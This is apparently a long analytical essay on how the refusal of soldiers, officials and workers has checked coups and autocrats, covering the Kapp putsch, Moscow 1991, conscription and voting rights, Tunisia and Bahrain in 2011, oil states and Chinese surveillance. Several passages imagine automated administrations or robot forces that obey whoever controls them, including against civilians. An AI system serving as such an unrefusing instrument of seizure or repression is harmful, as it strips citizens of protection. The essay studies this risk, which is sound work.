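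In Moscow in August 1991, soldiers and officers helped defeat a coup by refusing to cooperate, as officials and strikers had in Berlin. Hardliners in the Soviet leadership, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, sent tanks into the city on 19 August to stop Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, called for a general strike, but most of the country went on working. Crowds gathered round the Russian parliament, a few tank crews joined them, and the commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building. The coup was over by 21 August. Whitehead (2021), in *People Standing against Tanks*, credits resistance by ordinary people and members of the elite, and the crowds surely influenced the officers, who would have had to kill a great many civilians to get inside. But the crowds were unarmed, so their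 protection depended on the men who had been ordered to attack. Machines that obeyed the plotters could have removed that protection, and the same problem would arise wherever protesters count on soldiers to hold their fire, as they did in the Arab uprisings of 2011.

### The Ruhr

After Kapp fled, the unions decided on 18 March to continue the strike until the government dealt with the conditions that had made the putsch possible. They wanted it to purge the administration of reactionaries, nationalize key industries and give unions a decisive say in forming governments. The Christian unions, which had joined the strike against Kapp, called this political blackmail and dropped out. The remaining unions settled for a promise that the government would take their demands into account, subject to the rights of parliament, and work resumed on 23 March.

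Schneider finds that the government broke most of these promises. It forced Noske out, but his successor made Seeckt, who had declined to defend the republic, head of the army. A court convicted only one of the plotters, Kapp's interior minister Traugott von Jagow, and gave him the minimum sentence because of his "selfless love of country". The broken promises fit Acemoglu and Robinson's account of concessions made under pressure. The government needed the unions for about ten days, and the unions tried to use that time to gain lasting control over the state but received only assurances.

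In the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, workers had taken up arms against the putsch, and many now fought on for the revolution they had hoped for in 1918. Some 50,000 or more joined what became known as the Red Ruhr Army, which controlled the region by 22 March. After negotiations failed, the government sent in the army and the Free Corps, including men who had supported Kapp two weeks earlier. These troops crushed the uprising by early April. More than 1,000 workers died, many of them in summary executions, and about 600 people died on the government's side.

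The government needed Ruhr coal as much in April as it had in March, but this did not protect the miners. Officials now obeyed ministers they regarded as legitimate, the Reichsbank paid the troops, and workers in the rest of Germany had gone back to their jobs. The comparison with the putsch is imperfect, because the unions had already called off their strike, so nobody tested a strike of 12 million people against a united government and army. The Ruhr workers were also fighting a war, in which soldiers had the advantage, and their armed rising frightened many people who had welcomed the strike. Still, the country's dependence on its workers as a whole did little to protect workers in one region once the others had stopped supporting them.

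### If the ministries or the railways had run themselves

Suppose that in 1920 software had issued the decrees, kept the accounts and paid the troops. Kapp would have needed access to the system but not a typist, and no Reichsbank official could have turned him away. If the system accepted orders from whoever occupied the Chancellery, he could have had a working administration by midday on Saturday. If it required credentials that the ministers had taken to Stuttgart, or could cancel from there, he would have been no better off than he was without the stamps. Brecht could hide the stamps because he happened to be in the building and thought of it. In an automated ministry, that kind of decision would belong to the few people who controlled access, not to the thousands of clerks who might otherwise have stalled.

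The strike would have gone ahead anyway. Soldiers can buy little with their pay when the shops are shut, and power workers could have shut down the ministry's computers by cutting off its electricity, unless it had its own generators. But Kapp could also have used the payment system to stop the wages of every public employee who stayed at home. He would probably have lasted longer than five days, and the outcome might then have depended on whether the strikers ran out of savings before his generators ran out of fuel.

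Automated power and transport would also have helped Kapp. A strike would still have closed many factories, but with water and trains running, it would not have isolated the troops or brought Berlin to a standstill. The officials and the Reichsbank could have gone on refusing, but they might not have. Many officials in the east had already gone over to Kapp, and those waiting in Berlin would have seen a city that seemed to function under its new chancellor. If they were as undecided as Kolb's description suggests, automated power and transport would have been more dangerous to the republic than automated ministries, though this is a guess about whether people would have kept their nerve.

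In 1933 the German labour movement gave in to Hitler without a fight. Schneider lists mass unemployment among the reasons, along with the split between the movement's parties, years of union decline and probably resignation before an opponent who seemed too strong. Mass unemployment differs from automation because factories still needed workers, but strikers whom employers could easily replace had lost much of the leverage they had in 1920.

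Automating the soldiers could have helped either side. Machines draw no wages, so the Reichsbank would have had less to withhold, and they would not have objected, as Ehrhardt did, to robbing the treasury. On the night of 12 March, however, the elected government was left defenceless because human officers refused to defend it. Machines that obeyed the defence minister would have confronted the brigade in the park, but if they had obeyed Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops in Berlin, they would have marched with it.

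## Mass armies, the vote and the end of conscription

The soldiers who marched on Berlin in 1920 came from the remains of a huge army. Germany had drafted 13.25 million men during the First World War, about a fifth of its population, and in 1919 it became a democracy in which women could vote as well as men. Britain widened its franchise in 1918, and France and Italy had universal suffrage by 1946, just after the Second World War. Many scholars think states gave people political rights because they needed them as soldiers. If they are right, replacing soldiers with machines could weaken democracy even in a country whose economy still depends on workers.

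### Railways and the mass army

States have needed millions of soldiers only since the nineteenth century. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and attributed both the rise and the decline of mass armies to technology. According to their 2012 working paper, a great power at war averaged about 95,000 troops in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Populations were growing too, so the share of people under arms stayed below 2 percent for three centuries before doubling to 3.4 percent in the twentieth.

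Earlier armies were small partly because they were hard to feed. Their food had to come by wagon or from the surrounding farms, and a large force soon ate everything those farms had. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Railways could carry enough food and ammunition for millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. Later, guided missiles and bombs let armies destroy distant targets with fewer people, and by the late 1970s Soviet planners feared that such weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army westwards across Europe.

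To test this account, Onorato and colleagues looked for sudden changes in the size of wartime armies at three dates. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, armies shrank by about 1.2 million men and the share fell by 2 percentage points. The French Revolution of 1789, which many historians credit with creating the nation in arms, had no detectable effect on army size across the great powers as a group.

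The evidence for railways is better than the evidence for missiles, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and those that acquired cruise missiles were also acquiring nuclear weapons and much else. Even the railway result changes considerably when both world wars are left out.

Mass armies also changed which people the state needed, because a government that wants a tenth of its population in uniform can't find them all among the destitute. Earlier recruiters had looked for men too poor to refuse even badly paid service, and severe punishments kept them in the army. States also hired foreigners, who made up about half the Dutch army at one time and over four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in some battles of the Thirty Years' War. Several states had conscription, but the better-off could usually avoid it or pay for a substitute. Most great powers closed these loopholes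 only after the railways came: Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874, Italy in 1907.

### Paying soldiers with votes

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, ask why a government would reward military service with the vote instead of money. In their model, a rich elite governs a country that wins its wars only if enough ordinary citizens fight hard, but officers can't watch everyone, so a conscript can hang back. Defeat would permanently cost everyone, including the elite, a share of their income, so the elite wants to reward soldiers who fight. It would rather promise them payments funded by taxes on the rich than give up power.

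Soldiers have reason to doubt this promise. The elite will keep paying just after a war, when another is fairly likely, but if peace lasts, the elite will need soldiers less and be tempted to stop. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, granting the vote soon after the war solves this problem because citizens can then set taxes themselves.

Some invented figures illustrate when the elite would make this concession. Suppose the payments would cost the elite 100 over a generation and democracy would cost it 150, because voters would tax the rich as heavily as they could. The chance of another war within that generation is 50 percent just after a war and 10 percent once peace has settled, and defeat would cost the elite 500. Stopping the payments in settled peace would then save the elite 100 and carry an expected loss of only 50. Soldiers can foresee this, so the promise of payments won't make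 them fight. Refusing them the vote just after the war would save the elite 150 but carry an expected loss of 250, so the elite grants the vote.

If defeat would cost the elite 2,000, its expected loss from not paying soldiers is 200 even in settled peace, more than the 100 it would save. Soldiers therefore know the elite will keep paying, and it doesn't have to concede the vote. If defeat would cost only 150, the expected loss is 75 even just after a war, less than the 100 saved, so the elite concedes nothing. Democracy is therefore most likely when the foreign threat is moderate.

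Ticchi and Vindigni use this result to explain why Germany, with powerful neighbours on both sides, built the most comprehensive social insurance in the world but left power with the elite, while Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, extended the vote. France fits this explanation less well. When it returned to mass conscription in 1872, France had just lost a war to Germany and still shared a border with it. On their account, a threat that serious should have produced pensions without votes, but France adopted a democratic constitution three years later. The German case is also inconclusive, because Acemoglu and Robinson explain the same welfare state by the strength of German workers.

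The timing of reforms around the First World War is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ticchi and Vindigni's list of countries that adopted universal suffrage in those years includes Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden, which were all neutral. Their soldiers weren't fighting, though the four countries had reason to fear being drawn into the war.

In the countries that did fight, it is hard to separate soldiers' leverage from workers'. President Woodrow Wilson told the US Senate in 1918 that votes for women were essential to winning the war, and some campaigners threatened to do less war work if women didn't get the vote. Women contributed mostly in factories and hospitals. In a total war the state needs both workers and soldiers, and governments may have extended the vote in return for the service of both.

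Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link between conscription and voting rights worldwide, using data from 1817 onward. Among countries where some men still couldn't vote, those without conscription had about a 1.5 percent chance of extending the vote to more men in a given year, in war or peace. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. These estimates adjust for wealth, urbanization and several other factors, but the data contain only 47 extensions, so fairly few wartime cases must account for the result.

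Conscription didn't make a country more likely to pass reforms that extended the vote only to women, as we'd expect if the vote was a reward for being drafted. It also didn't make a transition to democracy more likely. In Germany, for example, all men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but Prussia's elite still controlled the government. Wartime conscripts seem to have had enough leverage to win the vote, but often not enough to win a government that voters could remove.

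### Armies without democracy

Infantry with guns had broken the dominance of armoured horsemen in Europe by about 1500, some four centuries before mass democracy. Ticchi and Vindigni can account for this delay because their theory applies only to mass armies, and early modern rulers relied on professionals. There were enough of these soldiers to win battles, but they were too easily replaced to bargain for much.

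Autocracies with mass conscript armies are harder for the theory to explain. Russia had conscription from the early eighteenth century and made it universal in 1874, but the tsars ruled without an elected parliament until the twentieth century. The Soviet Union and Communist China also relied on conscripts. Chinese peasants who fought for the Communists in the 1940s were rewarded with land rather than the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni's model allows for such economic rewards where the threat is great. But a theory that can explain both the vote and its absence needs an independent measure of the threat, and Ticchi and Vindigni rely mainly on geography and their reading of each country's history.

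Britain is also a problem for the link between conscription and the vote, because it extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscription or a war on the scale of Napoleon's. Ticchi and Vindigni accept that these reforms had other causes, including fear of revolution and rivalry within the elite.

Civilian gun ownership correlates only weakly with democracy. Von Knebel mentions Libya, where people owned about 15.5 guns per 100 residents in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi. Owning a rifle evidently gives a citizen much less leverage than belonging to an army that can't manage without him.

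### After the draft

Britain, the United States and much of Europe remained democracies after they ended conscription, and none took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. This suggests that democracy did not depend on the need for citizen soldiers. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Much of Europe followed after the Cold War, including France and Spain in 2001, Italy in 2005 and Germany in 2011. The United States had lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. It has kept that voting age since the draft ended.

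This is only a partial experiment. Governments chose when to end the draft, generally when they felt safe, and they could bring it back if they needed it. Their countries were also rich, and by Boix's figures rich democracies hardly ever broke down anyway.

Perhaps people no longer needed much leverage as soldiers because they had enough as workers and voters. These governments depended on taxes from wages, and politicians who attacked voters' rights risked losing office. Britain's nineteenth-century reforms also suggest that people can win political rights without being drafted. This would be good news for citizens if AI automated force first, at least while the economy still needed them. But all of these countries still needed workers, and none had soldiers who couldn't refuse an order, so the end of the draft can't show how well strikes and votes would work against a government with such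 soldiers.

Another explanation is that volunteer armies still depend on people. Volunteers can refuse to enlist, leave when their contracts end, or disobey an order to fire on a crowd. They also seem no more dangerous to democracy than conscripts, since Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription made no difference to how often democracies broke down or suffered coups. Argentina had conscripts when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts took part in Chile's coup of 1973. French conscripts helped defeat a revolt against President Charles de Gaulle by refusing to obey their officers, but Ingesson and colleagues regard this as an exception. Ordinary soldiers find it hard to coordinate a refusal, and officers' attitudes probably matter more.

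That finding makes the end of the draft look less risky, but it also suggests that ordinary soldiers protect against a coup less than people tend to assume. If officers are the main safeguard, a government could lose much of it by automating command, even if it still had plenty of soldiers.

If habit and law are preserving rights for now, the damage may also take more than fifty years to appear. Economic concessions might go first. Ingesson and colleagues cite research by Scheve and Stasavage, who found that governments raised taxes on the rich in the world wars to compensate those who fought. The top rates of income tax in Britain and the United States are far lower now than in the 1970s, but unions have also declined and capital moves abroad more easily, so the end of the draft need not be the reason. Recent attacks on democratic institutions also show no obvious link to the end of conscription.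 Hungary ended conscription in 2004 and its government weakened the courts and the press in the following decade, but so did the government of Turkey, which kept conscription.

Of the explanations for why democracy survived the end of conscription, governments' continued dependence on volunteers is the hardest to dismiss, because it applied in every country that ended the draft. Governments needed far fewer soldiers, but those they kept were still people who could refuse. Democracy's survival since 1973 is therefore only weak evidence about what would happen if machines replaced soldiers.

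Some European governments have since found that they need more soldiers than they can recruit. Lithuania decided to bring back conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2023. Croatia's parliament voted in October 2025 to restore compulsory service, which it had suspended in 2008, with two months of training for young men from 2026. Under a German law that took effect in January 2026, men turning 18 must answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, but service remains voluntary unless parliament votes to make it compulsory. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the main reason for these changes, along with a shortage of volunteers and reservists and doubts about how far Europe can rely on American protection.

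So the decline of the mass army that Onorato and colleagues describe may not be permanent. These governments can't offer the vote in return for service, since their recruits already have it. Germany is instead offering volunteers about €2,600 a month. Young people who refuse to join can still put pressure on the government, but this will probably lead to better pay or compulsion rather than new political rights.

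### The gun and the drone

Machines could end this dependence on recruits. The economics writer Noah Smith predicted in 2013 that drones would take away the power that guns had given ordinary people, and he returns to the argument in *The future of war is the future of society* (2025). In 1400, he writes, the best soldier was a nobleman on horseback who had trained all his life, but a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot him down. Guns were cheap and almost anybody could use one, so power on the battlefield came to depend on large numbers of ordinary men. The AK-47 let guerrillas defy the strongest states. Smith expects autonomous drones to become cheaper than infantry at any scale, since machines are getting cheaper while people's wages, and the value societies put on their lives, keep rising.

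Smith says he is no expert on military technology, but the first part of his prediction has held up well. Drones now cause most daily casualties in Ukraine, although people still pilot most of the drones. His political claim is harder to test. He notes that the great gunpowder wars came long after the invention of the gun, because states first had to learn to collect the taxes and build the bureaucracies that large armies required. This delay helps explain why guns didn't quickly lead to democracy. But if a weapon can take centuries to change politics, almost any later political change can be attributed to it.

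Harold James, a historian at Princeton, made a similar argument in Project Syndicate in 2023. European aristocrats could claim political power because they fought, he writes, and they lost their legitimacy after they stopped. Mass armies then made war and politics more democratic, and James thinks automated war is moving power away from the people again. He points out that Vladimir Putin has relied on mercenaries, prisoners and men from Russia's outlying regions to fight in Ukraine, sparing the populations of Moscow and St Petersburg. A ruler who still needs soldiers can therefore reduce soldiers' leverage by choosing people who have little of it, much as recruiters did before the railways.

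Smith wants the United States to adapt its institutions and industry while keeping the benefits of liberal democracy, and he doesn't conclude that democracy is doomed. A bleaker version of the argument holds that if riflemen made popular government possible, it may not survive once armies stop needing them. A state with robot soldiers would no longer need popular support to fight. The robots would follow orders that people would refuse, and surveillance would make it easy to find and kill dissenters. The government could ignore a protest of a million people, though a single hacker or saboteur might still do it serious harm.

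One reply is that winning a battle is easier than controlling a hostile population. American forces defeated the armies of Iraq and the Taliban in weeks, but spent years fighting insurgents. Occupiers have to get people to accept a government, or at least to go to work and stop sabotaging power lines. It isn't clear that robots would be better at this than soldiers. A large enough uprising can put a government in the position of an occupier in its own country. Its rulers would still need legitimacy, which democracies are good at providing because people who dislike the government can hope to vote it out.

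This reply is convincing as long as the ruler wants something only a cooperative population can provide. A modern economy produces little if its engineers, drivers and nurses stay at home, and machines that guard the streets can't do much about that. If the ruler wants only a mine or an oilfield, and robots can work it as well as guard it, he needs much less from the people who live nearby. They could still attack it, so he might have to keep fighting them, drive them out or kill them. Robots under his control would do that even where human soldiers might refuse.

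Smith thinks future wars may go to the country that can build the most drones. If people still make the parts, run the factories and maintain the power supply, a government with an army of drones has to keep those workers on its side or force them to work. If AI automates force before work, people might therefore be able to resist more effectively as factory workers than as soldiers. They would lose that leverage once machines could build the drones too.

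## Tunisia and Bahrain in 2011: who staffs the army and police

Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fled on 14 January 2011 after four weeks of demonstrations. In Bahrain, a small island monarchy in the Gulf, protests began a month later, and the king's forces had cleared the streets by mid-March. Bahrain's government depended much less than Tunisia's on its own citizens for both money and force. Although neither ruler had machines to replace his soldiers, Bahrain therefore offers some evidence of what happens to people whom a state can largely do without.

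### Whose money and whose soldiers

Tunisia produced little oil, and its government relied mainly on domestic taxes. Its farms, factories and hotels employed Tunisians. The country had very few foreign workers and was better known for sending its own to Europe. Conscripts filled much of the army. Daily News Egypt's *Tunisian army emerges strong from people’s revolt* put the army at about 35,000 men and the police at about 100,000. Ben Ali feared a military coup, so he favoured the police and kept the army weak.

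Much of the evidence on Bahrain comes from an inquiry that the king set up in July 2011 under a group of international jurists. It severely criticized his government, which makes its findings more credible. *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011) records that oil made up about 79 percent of the country's exports and that the state charged no income tax. Oil and gas supplied an estimated 70 to 85 percent of government revenue in those years. More than four-fifths of the oil came from an offshore field that Bahrain shares with Saudi Arabia, so the treasury depended more on Saudi goodwill than on the work of most Bahrainis. Foreigners made up around 83 percent of the workforce.

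Most Bahraini citizens are Shia Muslims, while the royal family is Sunni. The armed forces employed about 12,000 people, including civilian staff, and many of them came from Iraq, Jordan, Syria, Pakistan and Yemen. Shia Bahrainis had long complained that few of them could get into the army, the police or the intelligence service. The commission reports this as a grievance and gives no count, but the foreign recruitment is consistent with it. The government mostly kept Shia citizens out of armed jobs but relied on them for administration. They held over half the senior posts in the industry ministry, according to a 2005 study that the commission cites, and were prominent in the health ministry too.

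### The order that Tunisia's general says he never received

The best-known explanation of Ben Ali's fall is that General Rachid Ammar, the head of the army, refused to fire on demonstrators. *Actions of the Tunisian Army in Gafsa in 2008*, by Signé and Smida, dates the refusal to 12 January and uses it to explain why such a feared regime collapsed so quickly. Admiral Jacques Lanxade, a former French ambassador to Tunisia, gave a newspaper much the same account. But Ammar told a military court in April 2011 that nobody had ever ordered him to shoot. His denial is hard to dismiss because the story had made him a national hero.

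In New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution*, the political scientist Sharan Grewal traces the story of Ammar's refusal to a rumour. Yassine Ayari, a blogger whose father was an army colonel, admitted in July 2011 that he had invented the refusal to destabilize the regime. Nobody has contradicted him, though nobody can confirm that he was the only source. According to Grewal, Ammar carried out his orders to the end. From 8 January his troops guarded police stations and ruling-party offices, which freed the police to confront the crowds.

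The refusals came from lower-ranking soldiers. Soldiers posted outside police stations often did not intervene when protesters attacked, and a few tried to protect the protesters from the police. Worldcrunch reports that witnesses in the town of Thala heard soldiers publicly order the police to stop killing people. But *Remembering January 2011 with Light on Tunisia Army Abuses* describes deadly mistakes by soldiers enforcing the curfew, and prosecutors later charged Ammar himself with homicide.

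Although the rumour was false, it emboldened protesters, who cheered the troops, and made police officers doubt that the army would back them up. On the evening of 13 January, some officers handed in their weapons at army barracks. The next afternoon Colonel Samir Tarhouni, the head of the police anti-terrorism brigade, took 11 men to the airport and seized 28 of the president's in-laws as they tried to leave. Other units joined him. The head of the presidential guard told Ben Ali that he could no longer guarantee the president's safety, and Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia, expecting to return within hours. Al Arabiya reports that those at a meeting at the interior ministry that night decided to keep him out.

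So the force that mutinied was the one Ben Ali had favoured, but the conscripts still had leverage. A retired general told Grewal that both Ben Ali and Ammar knew the army would not have obeyed an order to shoot. If that is right, the soldiers' likely refusal protected the crowds before any soldier had to disobey an order, and it also made the rumour believable. Policemen would have had less reason to believe that an army of robots had changed sides, unless they thought someone had hacked it.

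Tunisian workers, like soldiers and police, withheld cooperation. Local branches of the national union federation called strikes, including a general strike on 12 January in Sfax, the second-largest city. The strikes put pressure on a government that depended on taxes, and they also brought people onto the streets. No one can tell from that week's events how much each effect mattered.

### Bahrain's strike and the dismissals

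Bahrain's protesters camped at a roundabout in the capital, Manama. Police cleared the camp on 17 February, and the General Federation of Bahrain Trade Unions called a general strike from 20 February to demand that the security forces withdraw. They withdrew, and the federation suspended the strike after a day. The strike may have contributed to the withdrawal, but the crown prince was also trying to open talks with the opposition.

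A second strike began on 14 March. The same day, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates began to arrive on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council, an alliance of Gulf monarchies. According to WKNO (2011), they came to end the uprising. The king declared a state of emergency on 15 March. The next day, Bahrain's police, backed by the army and National Guard, cleared the roundabout again. The federation called off the strike on 22 March, after senior officials assured it that strikers would not be punished.

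Employers and ministries then began dismissing people. Bassiouni and colleagues count 2,464 dismissals in private companies and 2,075 in the public sector, although another part of their report gives slightly lower figures. Human Rights Watch (2011) notes that the state partly owned many of the companies. The usual reason was absence from work, but managers at Gulf Air, the national airline, admitted to the commission that they had assumed absent staff were at the protests. Some Shia employees lost their jobs while Sunni colleagues who had also stayed away kept theirs.

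The government replaced at least some of those who refused. Volunteers stood in for striking teachers in February. Batelco, the telephone company, dismissed 172 people and had hired 96 replacements by August, and the civil service took on 615 new employees after the protests began. Some people in the security services refused too. The commission received information that the interior ministry had arrested 110 of its own staff for staying away from work or disobeying orders. The Kapp government had collapsed when officials and workers refused together, but in Bahrain enough police and soldiers kept obeying to carry out the crackdown.

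The unrest did hurt the economy. In a survey by the Bahrain Chamber of Commerce, 84.6 percent of businesses said they had lost income. When asked how losing employees had affected them, 45 percent said business had partly stopped and 22 percent said it had stopped completely. However, 90 percent of companies said they had received government support. The survey covers the whole crisis, so it can't show how much damage the strike alone did. It does suggest one reason the strike failed to move the government, which had oil money to help firms that were losing income.

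The commission counted 35 deaths between 14 February and 15 April. It attributed 13 civilian deaths to the security forces and five more to torture, and could not establish who was responsible for another eight. Four foreign workers, four police officers and a soldier also died. The commission listed 11 later deaths as possibly linked to the unrest, and the US government's *Human Rights Report* puts the total for the year at 52. More people died in Tunisia, where an official inquiry later counted over 300 deaths, so the regime that fell had killed more of its citizens than the one that survived.

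### How the workers got their jobs back

By November 2011 the civil service had reinstated 1,682 of the 2,075 public employees. Private companies had taken back only 820 of their 2,464 by the end of October, according to the labour ministry. That number may be too high, because Gulf Air told the commission that several people it had reported as reinstated were new recruits. The airline had also stopped at least eight reinstatements on orders from the National Security Agency.

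Much of the pressure to reinstate dismissed workers came from outside the workplace. The king publicly ordered institutions to work towards reinstating them on 28 August, while his commission was collecting evidence. The US Labor Department's office for labour complaints under trade agreements (OTLA) was reviewing a claim that the dismissals broke Bahrain's agreement with the United States. Union representatives had filed a complaint at the International Labour Organization, and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) demanded in *Bahraini King's Law-Reform Promise a Positive Sign* that employers take everybody back.

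Bahrain's government had reason to respond to foreign pressure, since it wanted foreign investment and relied on American protection. Some employers may also have struggled without experienced staff. The workers got their jobs back, but not the elected government that many of them had wanted. Foreign pressure could win back their jobs because the king gave up little by agreeing. He could afford a few thousand salaries, and the workers had already lost the strike.

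### Do defections decide uprisings?

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2008) tried to measure how much the security forces matter. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces stopped carrying out orders.

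That multiple must refer to odds, because multiplying any probability above about 2 percent by 46 gives more than 100 percent. Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of success without defections, or odds of one to nine. Taken at face value, the estimate means that defections would raise those odds to 46 to nine, a chance of about 84 percent.

The comparison can't be taken at face value, though, because soldiers and police watch who is winning. An officer who expects the government to fall has good reason to abandon it first. In that case the approaching success causes the defection, but the comparison still attributes the success to the defection. The dataset records each campaign as a single case, so it shows whether forces defected but not whether they did so before or after the government began to lose. Tarhouni's mutiny is ambiguous in the same way. His men were short of tear gas,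 the crowds were growing, and he wanted a way for the security forces to survive the revolution even if Ben Ali did not. The mutiny may have brought Ben Ali down a few days early, or it may just have saved Tarhouni from falling with him.

Tunisia also shows how easily a researcher could misclassify a defection. A dataset built on the newspapers of January 2011 would have recorded a refusal by the head of the army and missed the police mutiny. Lists of campaigns may also leave out protests that governments crushed on the first day. Chenoweth and Stephan's figures establish that successful nonviolent campaigns and defections very often go together, but not how many of those campaigns would have failed against forces that could not defect.

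In Bahrain, foreign recruits had less reason than Tunisian conscripts to change sides. They had few relatives in the crowds and owed their jobs, and often their right to live in the country, to the government. Many protesters resented their presence and were unlikely to welcome them as allies. But Sunni Bahrainis also served, and some Sunnis feared that the opposition would set up an Islamic state like Iran's. Those soldiers might have stayed loyal even if the army had hired no foreigners. Recruiting forces that differed from the Shia majority, whether in nationality or in religion, may have protected the king.

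That distance limits the protection that Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens to get from human soldiers and police. The Tunisian police and army came from much the same population as the protesters, while most Shia Bahrainis faced forces in which they had few relatives or friends. A ruler who automated production could likewise recruit soldiers from a loyal minority or from abroad, leaving everyone else much less safe.

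### Oil as a substitute for workers

Rentier states are the nearest existing parallel to automating production first, which is why The Intelligence Curse compares future AI revenue with oil. A government that sells oil can do without most of its citizens' taxes, so it has less need to give them a say in return. In Bahrain, the oil kept its value whether or not teachers and airline staff came to work. For the treasury, much of the economic function was therefore close to automated, even though people still did the work.

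Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. The relationship held outside the Middle East and after he adjusted for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments keep people quiet with low taxes and generous spending. They can also afford larger security forces. And oil wealth can make a country richer without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that make them more likely to demand democracy. Bahrain's lack of an income tax fits the first explanation, and its foreign recruits fit the second.

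Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that comparisons between countries can't show that oil causes dictatorship. Bad government under a dictatorship may keep a country from developing other industries and so make it look dependent on oil, and many oil states had autocratic rulers before anyone drilled a well. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back as far as 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and several tests suggested that relying on these resources benefited democracy.

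Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period Haber and Menaldo studied hides a break in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took control of the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after this change. This is a reasonable answer because the rentier argument is about the money rulers receive, not how much oil their country has. But choosing the break after seeing the results makes it easier to find an effect, and relatively few countries earn enough from oil to test for one.

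The evidence supports a limited version of the rentier argument. Oil money probably helps existing autocrats stay in power, but there is little sign that it turns secure democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Ross's reply also suggests that the argument would apply to AI only if the government received the profits. If machines did most of a country's work but their owners kept the profits abroad, the government would lose its revenue from wages without gaining the independence that oil gives a Gulf monarch.

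A ruler with oil revenue can still depend on workers. In late 1978 strikers in Iran's oil industry cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million, and the Shah lost much of his income while millions marched against him. The army declared itself neutral and his regime fell in February 1979. Because so much revenue came from one industry, a small part of the workforce could badly damage the government's finances. An AI economy might depend in the same way on the staff of a few data centres and power stations, unless machines could run those too.

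### Where the comparison with automation breaks down

Foreign police can still go home, demand more pay or refuse a particularly brutal order, and their own governments can call them back. Bahrain needed thousands of them and had to house them and worry about how they got on with everyone else. None of these reasons to stop would apply to machines. The king's forces therefore show how a ruler can make refusal less likely, but not what citizens would face if nobody in the ranks could refuse.

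Bahrain's allies also make the outcome hard to interpret. Bahraini units carried out the second clearing of the roundabout, and they might have managed it alone. But everyone in the ranks, including anyone thinking of changing sides, knew that Saudi Arabia would not let the monarchy fall. No foreign army came to help Ben Ali. If one had arrived in Tunis, Tarhouni might well have stayed at his post.

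Oil governments tend to buy consent as well as impose obedience. In February 2011 Bahrain's king promised every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650. The following month Saudi Arabia announced 60,000 new jobs in its interior ministry. The spending suggests that these rulers still feared their citizens even though they didn't need most of their taxes. Bahrain, which has much less oil than its neighbours, could not buy off everybody waiting for a house or a decent job.

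Citizens with public jobs can refuse to work, even if the government employs them mainly to keep them content. When clerks, nurses and teachers stay away, offices, wards and schools close. Bahrain's rulers responded to such absences in 2011 by dismissing about 2,000 public employees, most of whom they later reinstated. People who received the same money as a benefit would have no work to withhold.

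## China: automated surveillance in an economy that needs workers

China's police are Chinese, unlike the foreign recruits Bahrain's king relied on, who had few ties to the crowds. But software now does much of the Chinese police's surveillance work. Cameras match faces against police databases, filters delete posts, and ticketing systems alert officers when someone on a blacklist tries to travel. Production still depends on tens of millions of factory workers. That makes China a case of the coercion-first order, but only a partial one, because the government still needs officers to use force. If they all stayed home, the software would still identify people, but nobody would detain them.

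Even automated surveillance in China relies on people. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes the system as a merger of digital technology and grassroots organizations. Residents' committees and neighbourhood wardens know who lives in which flat and who has been complaining, and during the pandemic they also guarded the gates of locked-down estates.

### What facial recognition does to unrest

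In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) investigated whether Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest and whether it then prevents further unrest. They compared 9,267 incidents reported between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

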